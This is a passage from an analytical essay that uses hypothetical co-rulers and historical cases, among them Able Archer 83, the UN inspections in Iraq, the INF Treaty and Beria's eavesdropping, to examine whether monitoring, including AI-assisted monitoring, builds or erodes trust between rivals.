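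A secret plan looks like an index, because Brandt didn't write it to impress anyone. It shows fairly well what Brandt can do, but it is a poor guide to what he wants. It is also an index only while Brandt thinks nobody is reading it. Once he knows that Adler has access to the server, any document there may be a signal meant for Adler.

### The war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies ran a project to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. It was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes the signs it was meant to cover, which included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving receptions abruptly, blood drives, the evacuation of museum collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. Nearly all of these can have innocent causes.

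From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83. In its scenario, Soviet troops invaded Western Europe and NATO responded with chemical and then nuclear weapons. The participants were rehearsing a nuclear attack on the Warsaw Pact, so the Soviets were in much the same position as Adler with his forty pages.

According to one account, this nearly started a war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said Moscow feared the exercise might be cover for a real first strike. He remembered urgent telegrams on 8 or 9 November. The fear would have had a basis in Soviet practice, since Moscow had used exercises as cover when it sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1990 the American president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".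 The board named RYaN as a major factor, though it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was difficult to gauge. After the report became public in 2015, Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of secret documents, argued that the Soviets had mistaken a war game for the prelude to an attack.

Miles disputes almost all of this, using records from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. He found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. The final list of 292 indicators dates from 1986. Many officials doubted that computers could do this work. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance, including the simulated use of nuclear weapons, and wrote that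 it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. The Politburo discussed domestic matters when it met on 15 November.

Some Soviet forces did go on higher alert, but Miles notes that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons. The timing is a useful index in Jervis's sense, because leaders who feared a hidden attack would hardly have relaxed just when it was most likely to come.

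Miles has the stronger evidence. The case for a war scare depends mostly on Gordievsky's memory. Nobody has found the telegrams, and Gordievsky later said the exercise was not a cause of urgent concern. But most KGB files remain closed to researchers, and some of Miles's witnesses were former officials who spoke many years later and had reputations to protect.

If Miles is right, the case is quite encouraging for monitoring, because the Warsaw Pact knew in detail about a NATO rehearsal for destroying it and stayed calm. It knew that NATO held similar exercises every year, so this one was no surprise. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. A Soviet general staff officer said that his side also listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's channels for nuclear orders, and believed it would recognise a real order. Adler might be in a similar position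 after ten years of watching Brandt's police rehearse arresting him every autumn. In the first month of monitoring he would have no such history, so the first plan he finds is probably the most dangerous.

The case is less reassuring in another respect. A Soviet first strike would very probably have brought nuclear retaliation, so even a frightened Politburo had a strong reason to wait. Adler may be able to disable Brandt's whole force in an evening, and would then have less reason to wait. In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, Torigian (2021) also questions how much the exercise can reveal about stability in a crisis. The exercise was familiar to the other side, which knew about it beforehand, so it is a weak test of whether leaders would panic at something new.

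Torigian suggests that a false alarm six weeks earlier is more revealing. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was false, and the general staff accepted his judgement at once. Some details are still disputed. The officers may have dismissed the alarm because they didn't expect an attack, because they didn't trust a system that was only a year old, or both. If distrust of the system helped them dismiss the alarm, a ruler with a better system won't have that protection.

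The war scare may have mattered most through its effect on Ronald Reagan. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended it, and he wondered what they had that anyone would want. Like Adler, he had found it hard to imagine anyone being afraid of him. Torigian writes that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare helped lead him to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow. If Miles is right, that belief was largely mistaken, but it still made him more careful. A ruler who overestimates a rival's fear can apparently do some good, as long as he doesn't mistake the fear for aggression.

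### Canada finds out

In the spring of 1935, a committee of the US House of Representatives published secret testimony by two American generals about new air bases, which came as an unpleasant surprise to Canada. *Not U.S.A. Policy*, a newspaper report from that week, describes General Kilbourne's suggestion that the United States might have to seize British and French islands in the Atlantic to keep an enemy from using them as air bases. He also discussed a "camouflaged" section of the bill, which would allow a military airfield near the Canadian border, disguised as a stopover for transcontinental flights. Although the testimony fell short of a finished war plan, it included an explicit intention to deceive, which Adler did not find in Brandt's document.

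President Franklin Roosevelt immediately disowned the generals' testimony. He wrote to the committee's chairman that it did not reflect the views, purposes or motives of the government (Roosevelt, 1935, *Letters Regarding the Perpetuation Peace and Friendship with Canada*). His Secretary of War replied that the officers had given only their personal opinions and would have spoken less freely if they had expected their testimony to be published. In London, The Spectator's *America's Unguarded Frontier* (1935) accepted that the president's "vehement disclaimer" had removed the offence. It assumed that the generals had Japan in mind as the enemy, and called the unguarded border a model for the world.

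When trust is high, a discovery like this can leave suspicion low. If a Canadian had put the chance that the United States was an aggressor at 1 per cent, and believed that only 30 per cent of peaceful neighbours would discuss such things, the testimony would have raised his estimate to just over 3 per cent. Adler held the same belief about peaceful neighbours but started at 20 per cent, so his estimate rose to 45 per cent.

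Roosevelt's disclaimer was a signal that an aggressor would also have sent. It worked because people were already inclined to believe him. Suppose Adler confronted Brandt with the plan, and Brandt replied that it was the private work of an overzealous deputy. This might well be true, given what Jervis wrote about how disorganised other governments are. But a plotter would say the same thing, and Adler would probably take it as a plotter's excuse. Brandt would also have to give something up, such as the jammers.

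The Canadian case is only modest evidence about trust, because Canada had few alternatives. It was far weaker than the United States and couldn't have gained anything by striking first. A ruler with a stronger army might have reacted with more hostility.

### Seven crises with plenty of information

The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarises a 1999 article, *The Surprising Logic of Transparency*, in which the political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied whether openness helps governments in a crisis. They examined seven cases, from the War of 1812 to the 1969 border dispute between China and the Soviet Union. By their account, neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. Finel and Lord concluded that transparency often made matters worse, and in one crisis a lack of it seemed to help ease tensions. They found its effect on the First World War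 unclear.

They thought the problem was often "noise", the mass of conflicting statements that an open society produces. Before the war of June 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics in the press. Newspapers emphasised the most belligerent statements and reported that Israelis were divided over how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. He had so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed.

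In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over territory on the Upper Nile. The free press in both countries published unauthorised opinions and played down conciliatory ones. The main policymakers ignored the newspapers and kept negotiating in secret, and France accepted a humiliating defeat. Finel and Lord thought that without transparency the crisis might never have occurred, or would have ended sooner and with less bitterness.

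This study is limited evidence because it covers only seven cases, and Finel and Lord chose them because a crisis had already broken out. If openness usually prevents crises, the cases where it succeeded would not be on their list. Lord later wrote that transparency is good for international politics on balance and may help prevent conflict in some cases.

Adler's access would also differ from Nasser's, because Nasser read what Israelis said in open newspapers, while Adler could read Brandt's actual orders. AI could also pick out the important material for Adler, but it would have to select which of Brandt's forty advisers to take seriously, and Adler's existing beliefs might well influence that choice. The crisis of 1898 suggests another drawback of total monitoring, since Britain and France needed a private channel to make concessions. If Costa can read everything Adler and Brandt say to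 each other, neither can back down privately.

Some disputes also have nothing to do with misreading. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, reports Lord's later argument that some conflicts of interest are real and that greater openness can expose existing hostility. If Brandt's private messages are full of contempt for Adler, translating them accurately won't improve relations.

### Asking a machine what the plan means

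RYaN's designers hoped a computer could combine hundreds of signs into one warning. They spent years arguing about which signs to include and how to weigh them, and Miles writes that the project had achieved nothing by the time it ended in 1991. A modern language model avoids part of that problem. Adler could give it the forty pages and ask whether Brandt meant to attack, and it would produce a fluent answer with reasons.

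The model would still need an estimate of how many peaceful rulers keep such plans. If it learned about plans mainly from history books, that estimate could be too low, because historians write at length about the plans that came before invasions and much less about the thousands that were never used and later shredded. The model might therefore associate plans with attacks more strongly than it should.

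The instructions Adler gives the system could push it in the same direction. Jervis described an experiment by Hans Toch and Richard Schulte in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. An AI system that Adler had trained or told to look for plots might acquire a similar habit, which it would apply to every document Brandt's staff produced. Human agencies have this problem too. By Gordievsky's account, KGB posts abroad had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it, so Moscow received the reports without being told that the posts doubted them.

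Adler could easily test his system by swapping the names in his own plan against Brandt and asking for an assessment. If the system rates the plan prudent when Adler is the author and hostile when Brandt is, its judgement depends on who wrote the plan, and Adler shouldn't go to war over it. He could also remove the names and dates from other rulers' old plans and test whether the system can tell which ones were used. Unpublished plans would be better for this second test, because the system might recognise published ones.

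Jervis recommended that leaders keep devil's advocates to defend unpopular interpretations, though he admitted that this takes resources and causes quarrels inside a government. A ruler could use a second AI system to produce the case for Brandt's innocence, which would take few resources and offend nobody. But Jervis also thought that advocates work best when they believe what they argue and have a stake in it, and he worried about analysts whose views are too similar. Two copies of one model may produce opposing arguments on command but still rely on the same important assumptions. If all three rulers bought the same model, they could also end up with the same low estimate of how many peaceful rulers keep contingency plans.

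### When there is no plan to find

So far Brandt hasn't known that Adler could read his files. As long as he doesn't know, Adler should be very reassured to find no plan of attack in them. If every aggressor keeps a written plan and Adler's system would certainly find it, finding nothing proves that Brandt is peaceful.

That can't last long once Brandt suspects that someone is reading. A peaceful Brandt will stop writing plans down to avoid alarming Adler, and an ambitious one will stop to avoid warning him. If both kinds of ruler leave a plan on the server 10 per cent of the time, Adler's mistrust stays at 20 per cent whether or not he finds one.

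Aggressors have more to lose from discovery, so they will probably be more careful. If only 5 per cent of them leave a plan where Adler can find it, compared with 20 per cent of defensive rulers, then finding no plan would slightly raise Adler's estimate of the chance that Brandt is an aggressor, to 23 per cent, while finding one would lower it to 6 per cent. Finding a plan for his own arrest should therefore reassure Adler, unless Brandt has anticipated this and planted it.

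Brandt loses little by keeping no written plan. In the past, a ruler without one was at a disadvantage because his staff needed weeks to work out which depots to occupy and in what order. An AI system that already had information on the city, the police units and the drones could draft a plan in minutes, on the night he wanted it. A rival who found no plan could therefore infer very little about how ready he was.

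A plan drafted that quickly may also be more dangerous than the old one. Officers who spend months on a plan have time to object to parts of it and agree on limits, such as leaving Costa alone or waiting for Adler to fire first. If the rulers stop keeping plans because they are watched, they also lose those discussions.

Adler could ask his own AI system to write the plan that Brandt would use against him. It would probably produce something close to the forty pages on the police server, because it would be working with the same drones, depots and jammers. When he later found Brandt's version, he would learn that Brandt had thought of the same plan.

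## Does being watched make a ruler easier to attack?

Adler probably has a plan for dealing with Brandt, and monitoring would improve it. Suppose Brandt wants to prove that he isn't building a secret force, so he gives Adler the depot records, the police rosters and the camera images from his headquarters. These may convince Adler that Brandt is harmless, but they will also show him which gate is unguarded when the shifts change.

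Access that proves a side is complying with an arms agreement can also reveal how to attack it. Scholars of arms control call this the transparency–security trade-off, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a model around it in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016, though rivals could often reach the same outcome more cheaply by agreeing not to arm. People usually explain the shortage of such agreements by the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman asked why a side that isn't cheating so seldom proves it by letting the other look wherever it likes.

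### How much Brandt has to show

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one side might arm and the other watches it. Here Brandt is the one who might arm, and Adler watches him. The model uses algebra, but invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose the two men are dividing something worth 100, such as control over the state's money and appointments. If they fought now, Adler would end up with 50 and Brandt with 30, and the fight would destroy the other 20. Brandt could also try to build extra robots in secret. Trying would reduce his payoff by 2, and he would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding before Adler next checks. If he succeeds, Adler will give him 70 rather than fight a stronger man.

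Without an agreement, Brandt will build the robots, and Adler, expecting this, will attack first. Both would do better if Adler paid Brandt not to build. Adler can offer up to 50, because fighting would leave him with only 50.

Brandt might accept the 50 and cheat. If his attempt succeeds, he gets 70. If it fails and Adler finds out, they fight and Brandt gets 30. If it fails and Adler doesn't find out, Brandt keeps his 50. After the cost of trying, cheating is worth 56 to Brandt on average if Adler never discovers a failed attempt, and 44 if he always does. At a one in two chance of discovery it is worth exactly 50, so Brandt gains nothing by cheating as long as Adler's chances are at least that good. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If we ignore the difference between gains now and gains later, it is:

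(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ(N − P) − k

Here λ is the chance that Brandt's secret buildup succeeds, and τ is the chance that Adler discovers a failed attempt. S is what the two men save by not fighting, N is Brandt's share once he is stronger, P is his share if Adler catches him, and k is the cost of trying. The faster Brandt can build and the more he would gain, the more closely Adler has to watch him. What he is building also matters. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and doesn't look like anything civilian.

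If Adler can meet the requirement with his own spies and cameras, he and Brandt can make what Coe and Vaynman call a "closed deal". If he can't, Brandt has to let him in, which makes it an "open deal".

Suppose first that monitoring tells Adler nothing useful except whether Brandt is cheating. Brandt then loses nothing by opening up further, so he can keep doing so until Adler is likely enough to catch him. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then always possible with less than perfect monitoring, even if Brandt's new force would be decisive and Adler would be slow to respond. With perfect monitoring, Adler would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming in the meantime.

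The proof relies on the assumption that little can change between checks. If Brandt had a 60 per cent chance of success before Adler's next check, cheating would be worth 52 to him even if Adler were certain to discover every failure, so an offer of 50 wouldn't stop him. The assumption is reasonable for battleships, which take years to build, but much less so for robots that are already deployed and need only a new instruction.

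### How much he can afford to show

Suppose that what Adler learns by watching also helps him in a fight. Brandt can always shut Adler out and build openly, which is worth 44 to him (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 − 2). Any deal must therefore give Brandt at least 44 and Adler at most 56. If Adler has learned so much that attacking an open Brandt is worth more than 56 to him, no division of the 100 will satisfy both men. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement.

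Whether any deal exists depends on how much each improvement in detection adds to Adler's prospects in a fight. Suppose his own spies would catch 20 per cent of failed attempts, and that whatever he gains in a fight by seeing more, Brandt loses:

| Adler's gain in a fight from each further 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter Brandt | Most detection Brandt can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
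|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 65% | 80% | Yes |
| 1.5 | 80% | 60% | No |

The first threshold rises with the danger because Adler has to keep a larger share of the 100 for peace to be worth more to him than attacking, which leaves less to reward Brandt for being honest. In the bottom row, any monitoring that would convince Adler would also tempt him to attack Brandt.

Mutual monitoring doesn't necessarily solve this, even though each man would be equally exposed. Coe and Vaynman also worked through a version in which both sides can arm and both can watch, and found that a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal. Adler can block Brandt's monitoring first, then attack while he can still monitor Brandt.

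In this model, Adler's monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest number of false alarms to make little difference, but a larger number to make deals harder, because Brandt might then be punished for cheating when he hadn't. A good detector could produce a thousand false alarms from a million messages, which would be a serious problem here.

They also assume that monitoring never helps the side being watched in a fight. They reason that if Brandt had defences strong enough to discourage Adler, he would have shown them already. But Brandt may be unable to prove that his defences are strong without showing how they work. Being watched could therefore make some rulers less attractive to attack.

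### Saddam's palaces

In the model, a ruler with no agreement refuses monitoring even when everyone knows he is arming, because being watched would make him more vulnerable in a fight. His refusal is therefore poor evidence of a plot, and Coe and Vaynman think the United States misread such a refusal in Iraq.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that were no longer running. Both governments would have been better off if Iraq had proved it had disarmed and the United States had left it alone.

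American intelligence couldn't establish this from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, and the inspectors learned of the rest only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002 American analysts relied almost entirely on presumption. They knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so finding nothing didn't reassure them.

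More intrusive inspections could have settled the question, but they would also have endangered Saddam's life. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. They also needed to question the staff of the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

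Coe and Vaynman take much of this from the work of Gregory Koblentz, who used captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. In some, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security. Most senior Americans took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some of their analysts suggested Saddam might be worried about his own safety.

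Another common explanation for Saddam's behaviour is that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, Koblentz found no evidence for this and a good deal against it. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is a bold claim, because Washington was trying to remove Saddam during the inspections and might have kept trying even if the inspectors had found nothing. But of their cases, this is still the most similar to the position of co-rulers, since the dangerous information concerned one man's houses and guards.

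It also shows how fear of exposure and demands for proof can strengthen each other. Washington kept asking for more access, Iraq kept resisting, and the resistance made Washington more suspicious. If Brandt refuses to let Adler inspect his house, Adler will probably ask to see the garage and the cellar as well, which will look to Brandt even more like preparation for a raid.

### Ships, silos and mobile missiles

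Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each side could see for itself. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about any new one, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Air forces and armies were harder to check because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers, and conscription could enlarge an army very quickly.

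Inspectors could have checked armies and air forces, as they had in Germany after the First World War. But Britain didn't want foreigners to see how little it had. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain was especially worried that France, a friendly power it had promised to defend, would stop relying on that promise if it saw how weak Britain was.

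The same thing could happen among three rulers. In the earlier example, Adler had a power of 5, Brandt 4 and Costa 3. Any group with more than half of the total power could remove everyone else, and no ruler could remove anyone alone. Now suppose that most of Brandt's robots don't work and his real power is only 1.5. The true total is then 9.5, and Adler has more than half of it. All three are safe while everyone believes that Brandt has 4. Accurate monitoring would show Adler that he could remove both colleagues by himself, so Costa would be in danger because of what Adler had learned about Brandt.

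During the Cold War, both superpowers recognised the trade-off early. In a 1951 report on disarmament proposals, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also give away more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, verified by inspectors. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately concluded that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either.

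The SALT I agreements of 1972 succeeded on similar subjects without inspectors. By then the United States had satellites that could count missile silos but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers, which each side could already see, instead of missiles.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Satellites alone couldn't verify this, because the missiles were small and crews could drive them around at night. In the early 1980s the United States had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials gradually realised that Soviet inspectors would then have the same rights in the United States, including in plants that worked on stealth aircraft and radar.

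The two sides then found a way to check the missiles without exposing so much. The Soviets made the banned SS-20 in the same plant as the SS-25, which they could keep, and the first stages of the two missiles were identical. American engineers developed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage, where the missiles differed, without anyone opening the container. The Americans knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but they thought this arrangement would detect enough.

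Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger. Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, objected that inspectors of the forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of the Soviet divisions there. Mikhail Gorbachev's Politburo outvoted him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leaders had decided that the generals mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, and that the Americans would learn little they could use in a war.

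These cases fit the theory well, and the rivalries they come from account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that doesn't mean the trade-off caused all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mostly from what officials said, and officials who have decided to sign a treaty have good reason to call its risks small. Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington in any case, which may have helped him see the inspections as harmless.

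Uppsala University (2026) concludes from the history of such treaties that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. It reports that the INF Treaty ended in 2019 and that New START, a treaty on the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, argue that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The disagreement matters a good deal for Adler and Brandt, who would want monitoring mainly because they don't trust each other. The INF Treaty offers some support for both views, since it depended on the scanner and also on Soviet leaders who had become less afraid of what the Americans might do.

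### Bedrooms, guards and passwords

To show that he isn't plotting, Brandt would have to expose the parts of his life where he could hide a plot. He could meet conspirators at home, so Adler would want to know who visits him there and when. A year of such records would also reveal Brandt's habits. An AI system could use them to predict where he will sleep next Thursday and which road he will take in the morning, so even months-old records could help someone kill him.

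Brandt's guards raise the same problem as Saddam's Special Security Office. If the robots that protect Brandt could also arrest Adler, Adler needs to know how many there are, what weapons they carry and where they are posted. That is most of what he would need to know to get past them.

How Brandt commands his AI systems is perhaps the most dangerous thing he could reveal. Adler wants to be sure the police robots will never move against him, so he asks who can give them orders, how they check that an order is real, and what they do if they lose contact with Brandt. With the answers, Adler might be able to send the robots a false order, or cut the connection at a moment when they would stand still. A human police force can usually keep working if its chief disappears, but a force that obeys one man might not, and anyone who knew this would have a strong reason to attack that man first.

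The inspections that worked for missiles won't help much with AI. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that INF inspectors relied on physical measurements, and that confirming what an AI model will do lies outside the methods of arms control. A scanner could distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 by its dimensions, but a robot secretly loyal to Brandt has the same dimensions as one that isn't. To tell them apart, Adler would have to examine the software, which would also let him practise defeating it.

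Brandt could open some places and keep others closed. Coe and Vaynman describe such a compromise in the nuclear agreement that the United States and other powers made with Iran. Inspectors got broad access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because visits to the bases could have helped the Americans choose targets. This left gaps, but Iran couldn't make a bomb without nuclear material, and the large plants that produce it are hard to hide.

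A build-up of robots has a similar bottleneck, since Brandt needs factories and chips. He could let Adler watch the factories while keeping his house and guards out of sight, and this would probably be enough for them to maintain an agreement on the size of their forces. But Brandt doesn't need a factory to attack with the robots he already has. The model is about arming, so it is less reassuring to a ruler who fears an imminent attack.

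Brandt also has to consider that Adler might pass information to Costa. The danger to Saddam came partly from what the United States could pass on to his enemies at home. Similarly, Adler could give Costa the guards' timetable in return for a favour without wanting to attack Brandt. An agreement between two rulers on how to use monitoring data would do little to prevent this unless Brandt could find out where the data went.

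### When the watcher uses AI

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman examined how new technology would affect the trade-off. She argued that a tool for checking an agreement is safer if the watched side can limit what it collects and can see that the limits are working. She called this "demonstrable control". A host can decide which rooms a human inspector enters and can confiscate his notes, but can't stop him from turning his head or remembering what he saw. Both sides can agree in advance where a fixed camera points and how sharp its picture is.

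Vaynman thought AI would perform badly by this standard. Brandt might hand over something that looks harmless, such as the electricity bills of every police station. Adler's system could combine them with traffic data and work out which stations are empty at night. Brandt used to have a fair idea of what he needed to hide, but he can't know what a system he has never seen can infer. Adler could show him how it works, but that would reveal Adler's capabilities, and even the people who built such a system can't fully explain its results. Vaynman concluded that AI would make agreements less likely overall, even though it would help states analyse what they collect.

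She also doubted that AI was reliable enough for this work, because it failed in strange and unpredictable ways. AI has improved a great deal since 2021, which weakens this objection but strengthens her first, because a more capable system can infer more from the same electricity bills.

Vaynman was more hopeful about small satellites. They watch from outside a country's borders and collect the same pictures whether or not there is an agreement, so signing one exposes nothing new. That helps agreements, but it may do little to reassure the ruler being watched. Suppose Adler's spying has already raised what he would get by fighting from 50 to 60, and lowered what Brandt would get from 30 to 20. They can still make a deal if Adler catches at least 83 per cent of failed attempts to build in secret, but he will now offer Brandt no more than 40, so Brandt has to accept less than before to keep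 the peace.

An essay in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to agreements between states on AI itself, and treats the trade-off as the first of three problems that make one another worse. It adds that some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A race for AI that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may give rivals no such reason for restraint. Co-rulers could face a similar problem if one expects to be able to disarm the others permanently.

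An agreement may also become harder to keep over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster, and its rival has less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the values chosen, but the same mechanism affects Adler and Brandt. If Brandt's chance of building in secret before the next check rises from 40 to 50 per cent, Adler has to catch 80 per cent of failures instead of half, even if watching gives him no advantage in a fight. The most that an attack can be worth to Adler without ruining the deal also falls from 56 to 52, so Brandt can safely show him less.

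### Spying that everyone knows about

Some evidence, however, favors monitoring. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that a pair was significantly less likely to have an armed dispute with high casualties if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong if both had them.

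Early and Gartzke explained why in an article for the Lowy Institute. An attacker who knows that a satellite can see his army gathering at the border loses the advantage of surprise and may decide not to attack. The other side worries less about surprise and has less reason to strike first. Satellites also help an attacker find targets, but Early and Gartzke think that an advantage everyone knows about usually leads to concessions instead of war. If a spy finds a weakness in the enemy's defences, however, his government can't use it as a threat, because the enemy would fix it. The government is therefore tempted to keep the discovery secret and save it for an attack.

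The result held after accounting for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But states with satellites tend to be rich and strong, and many also have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to be sure that the satellites themselves kept the peace. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) also links satellites to peace, using the history of the two superpowers to argue that satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of information and made it easier for the two states to live with each other.

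In September 1961, however, a US National Intelligence Estimate based partly on pictures from the new Corona satellites put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at between 10 and 25, far fewer than Washington had feared. That same month, with Berlin in crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen described in a memorandum how a small surprise attack might destroy most of the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. Nobody could guarantee that every Soviet weapon would be destroyed on the ground, and President Kennedy never ordered the attack. In October his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, spoke publicly about American superiority, so Moscow knew that the Americans had discovered its weakness. The next year Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, which historians often explain partly as an attempt to catch up.

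The satellites had therefore made an attack look more promising to the side that was watching, as Coe and Vaynman's model would predict. Peace held because even a few surviving missiles could have destroyed American cities. Adler might face no such retaliation if he could disable all of Brandt's robots at once.

Satellites have been most useful in war when only one side had them. Iraq bought satellite pictures from France until it invaded Kuwait in 1990, when France refused to sell it any more. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* describes how this left the United States with a temporary monopoly, which helped it win the Gulf War. If Adler can see Brandt but Brandt can't see Adler, they are more like the United States and Iraq than like the pairs of satellite owners for which Early and Gartzke found the strongest effect.

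Losing surprise doesn't always stop an attacker. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Early and Gartzke noted in Good Authority that everyone could see the Russian build-up, and suggested that the size of an invasion without surprise might make Vladimir Putin hesitate, but he invaded anyway. They had also cautioned that satellites show what an army is doing but not why, and one war doesn't refute a statistical pattern. Gartzke and Early later wrote that knowing where Russia was about to strike helped Ukraine prepare its defences and take the initiative.

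The pattern probably applies only weakly to co-rulers. Satellites prevent surprise attacks by detecting large armies on the move, but robots that already guard a colleague don't need to move into position. Monitoring would also give Adler much better targeting information than a satellite gives a state, since it is easier to hit one man in a known bedroom than to defeat a country.

A weak state can give up some territory or trade and remain about as well defended as before, but Brandt may have to concede a depot or a police unit to Adler, which would leave Brandt weaker the next time Adler wants something.

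It still matters whether the monitoring is open. If Adler learned about the unguarded gate from cameras that Brandt agreed to share, Brandt can see the same pictures and post a guard. If Adler found the gate by breaking into the police network, he has to decide whether to use it before Brandt notices.

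## What happened when rulers spied on one another?

If Brandt discovers that Adler has broken into the police network, he has to decide what to do about a colleague who spies on him. Several real leaders have been in that position, faced with hidden microphones, stolen papers and tapped telephones. None of their cases involved AI, and few were between equals, but they show how people at the top of a government actually reacted, which has to be assumed in the models.

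Spying can change relations between rulers through what the spy learns. It can also change them when the target finds out, even if the spy has learned nothing, because the target takes offence and wonders what the spying was for. And whoever runs the surveillance gains power over everyone being watched, sometimes including the ruler he works for. A leader who loses power after a wiretapping scandal may have lost it for any of these reasons, or for one unrelated to spying.

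### Fear of Beria's microphones

When Stalin died in March 1953, power in the Soviet Union passed to a small group of his associates. Georgii Malenkov became premier. Lavrentii Beria, one of his deputies, also ran the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which controlled the political police and had its own armed forces. Nikita Khrushchev worked in the party's central apparatus and seemed unlikely to become the top leader. They sat with older leaders such as Viacheslav Molotov on the Presidium, which had replaced the Politburo. In June the others arrested Beria and later had him executed.

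Torigian, in *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, rejects the common view that Beria's colleagues removed him over policy. They mostly agreed with his reforms, and although they later accused him of going too far on East Germany, Molotov had taken a similar position. Beria also worked hard at being liked. He released Molotov's wife the day after Stalin's funeral and suggested building country houses for the leadership. If Khrushchev didn't telephone him for a day, Beria would ring to ask why. Khrushchev later told the party's Central Committee that he had started to wonder what all this affection was for.

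Beria's colleagues feared what he could find out about them and what he already had on file. Several believed that he had used compromising material against them before. By the summer he had arrested a former police investigator who could make accusations against Malenkov and Khrushchev. In his rough notes for the meeting at which they arrested Beria, Malenkov called for better control of eavesdropping, because "comrades are unsure of who is listening to whom".

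The evidence that Beria eavesdropped on the other leaders is much weaker than the evidence that they feared he did. Nikolai Bulganin, the defence minister, told the Central Committee that the Presidium had confiscated recordings of five leaders, including himself. But he was speaking to people who needed convincing that Beria's arrest had been necessary, and under interrogation Beria denied ordering any such eavesdropping. In 1957 Malenkov and Khrushchev recalled that they had refused to talk at Malenkov's home for fear of microphones, and had later learned that there weren't any. Beria may have recorded them somewhere else.

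Given Beria's reputation, even information he hadn't asked for could hurt him. According to the memoirs of Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior officer in the ministry, a Georgian playwright sent Beria's secretariat a memo claiming that Malenkov had copied a speech from a tsarist minister. Beria ignored the memo, but it reached Malenkov's office, and Malenkov had no easy way of knowing that Beria hadn't requested it.

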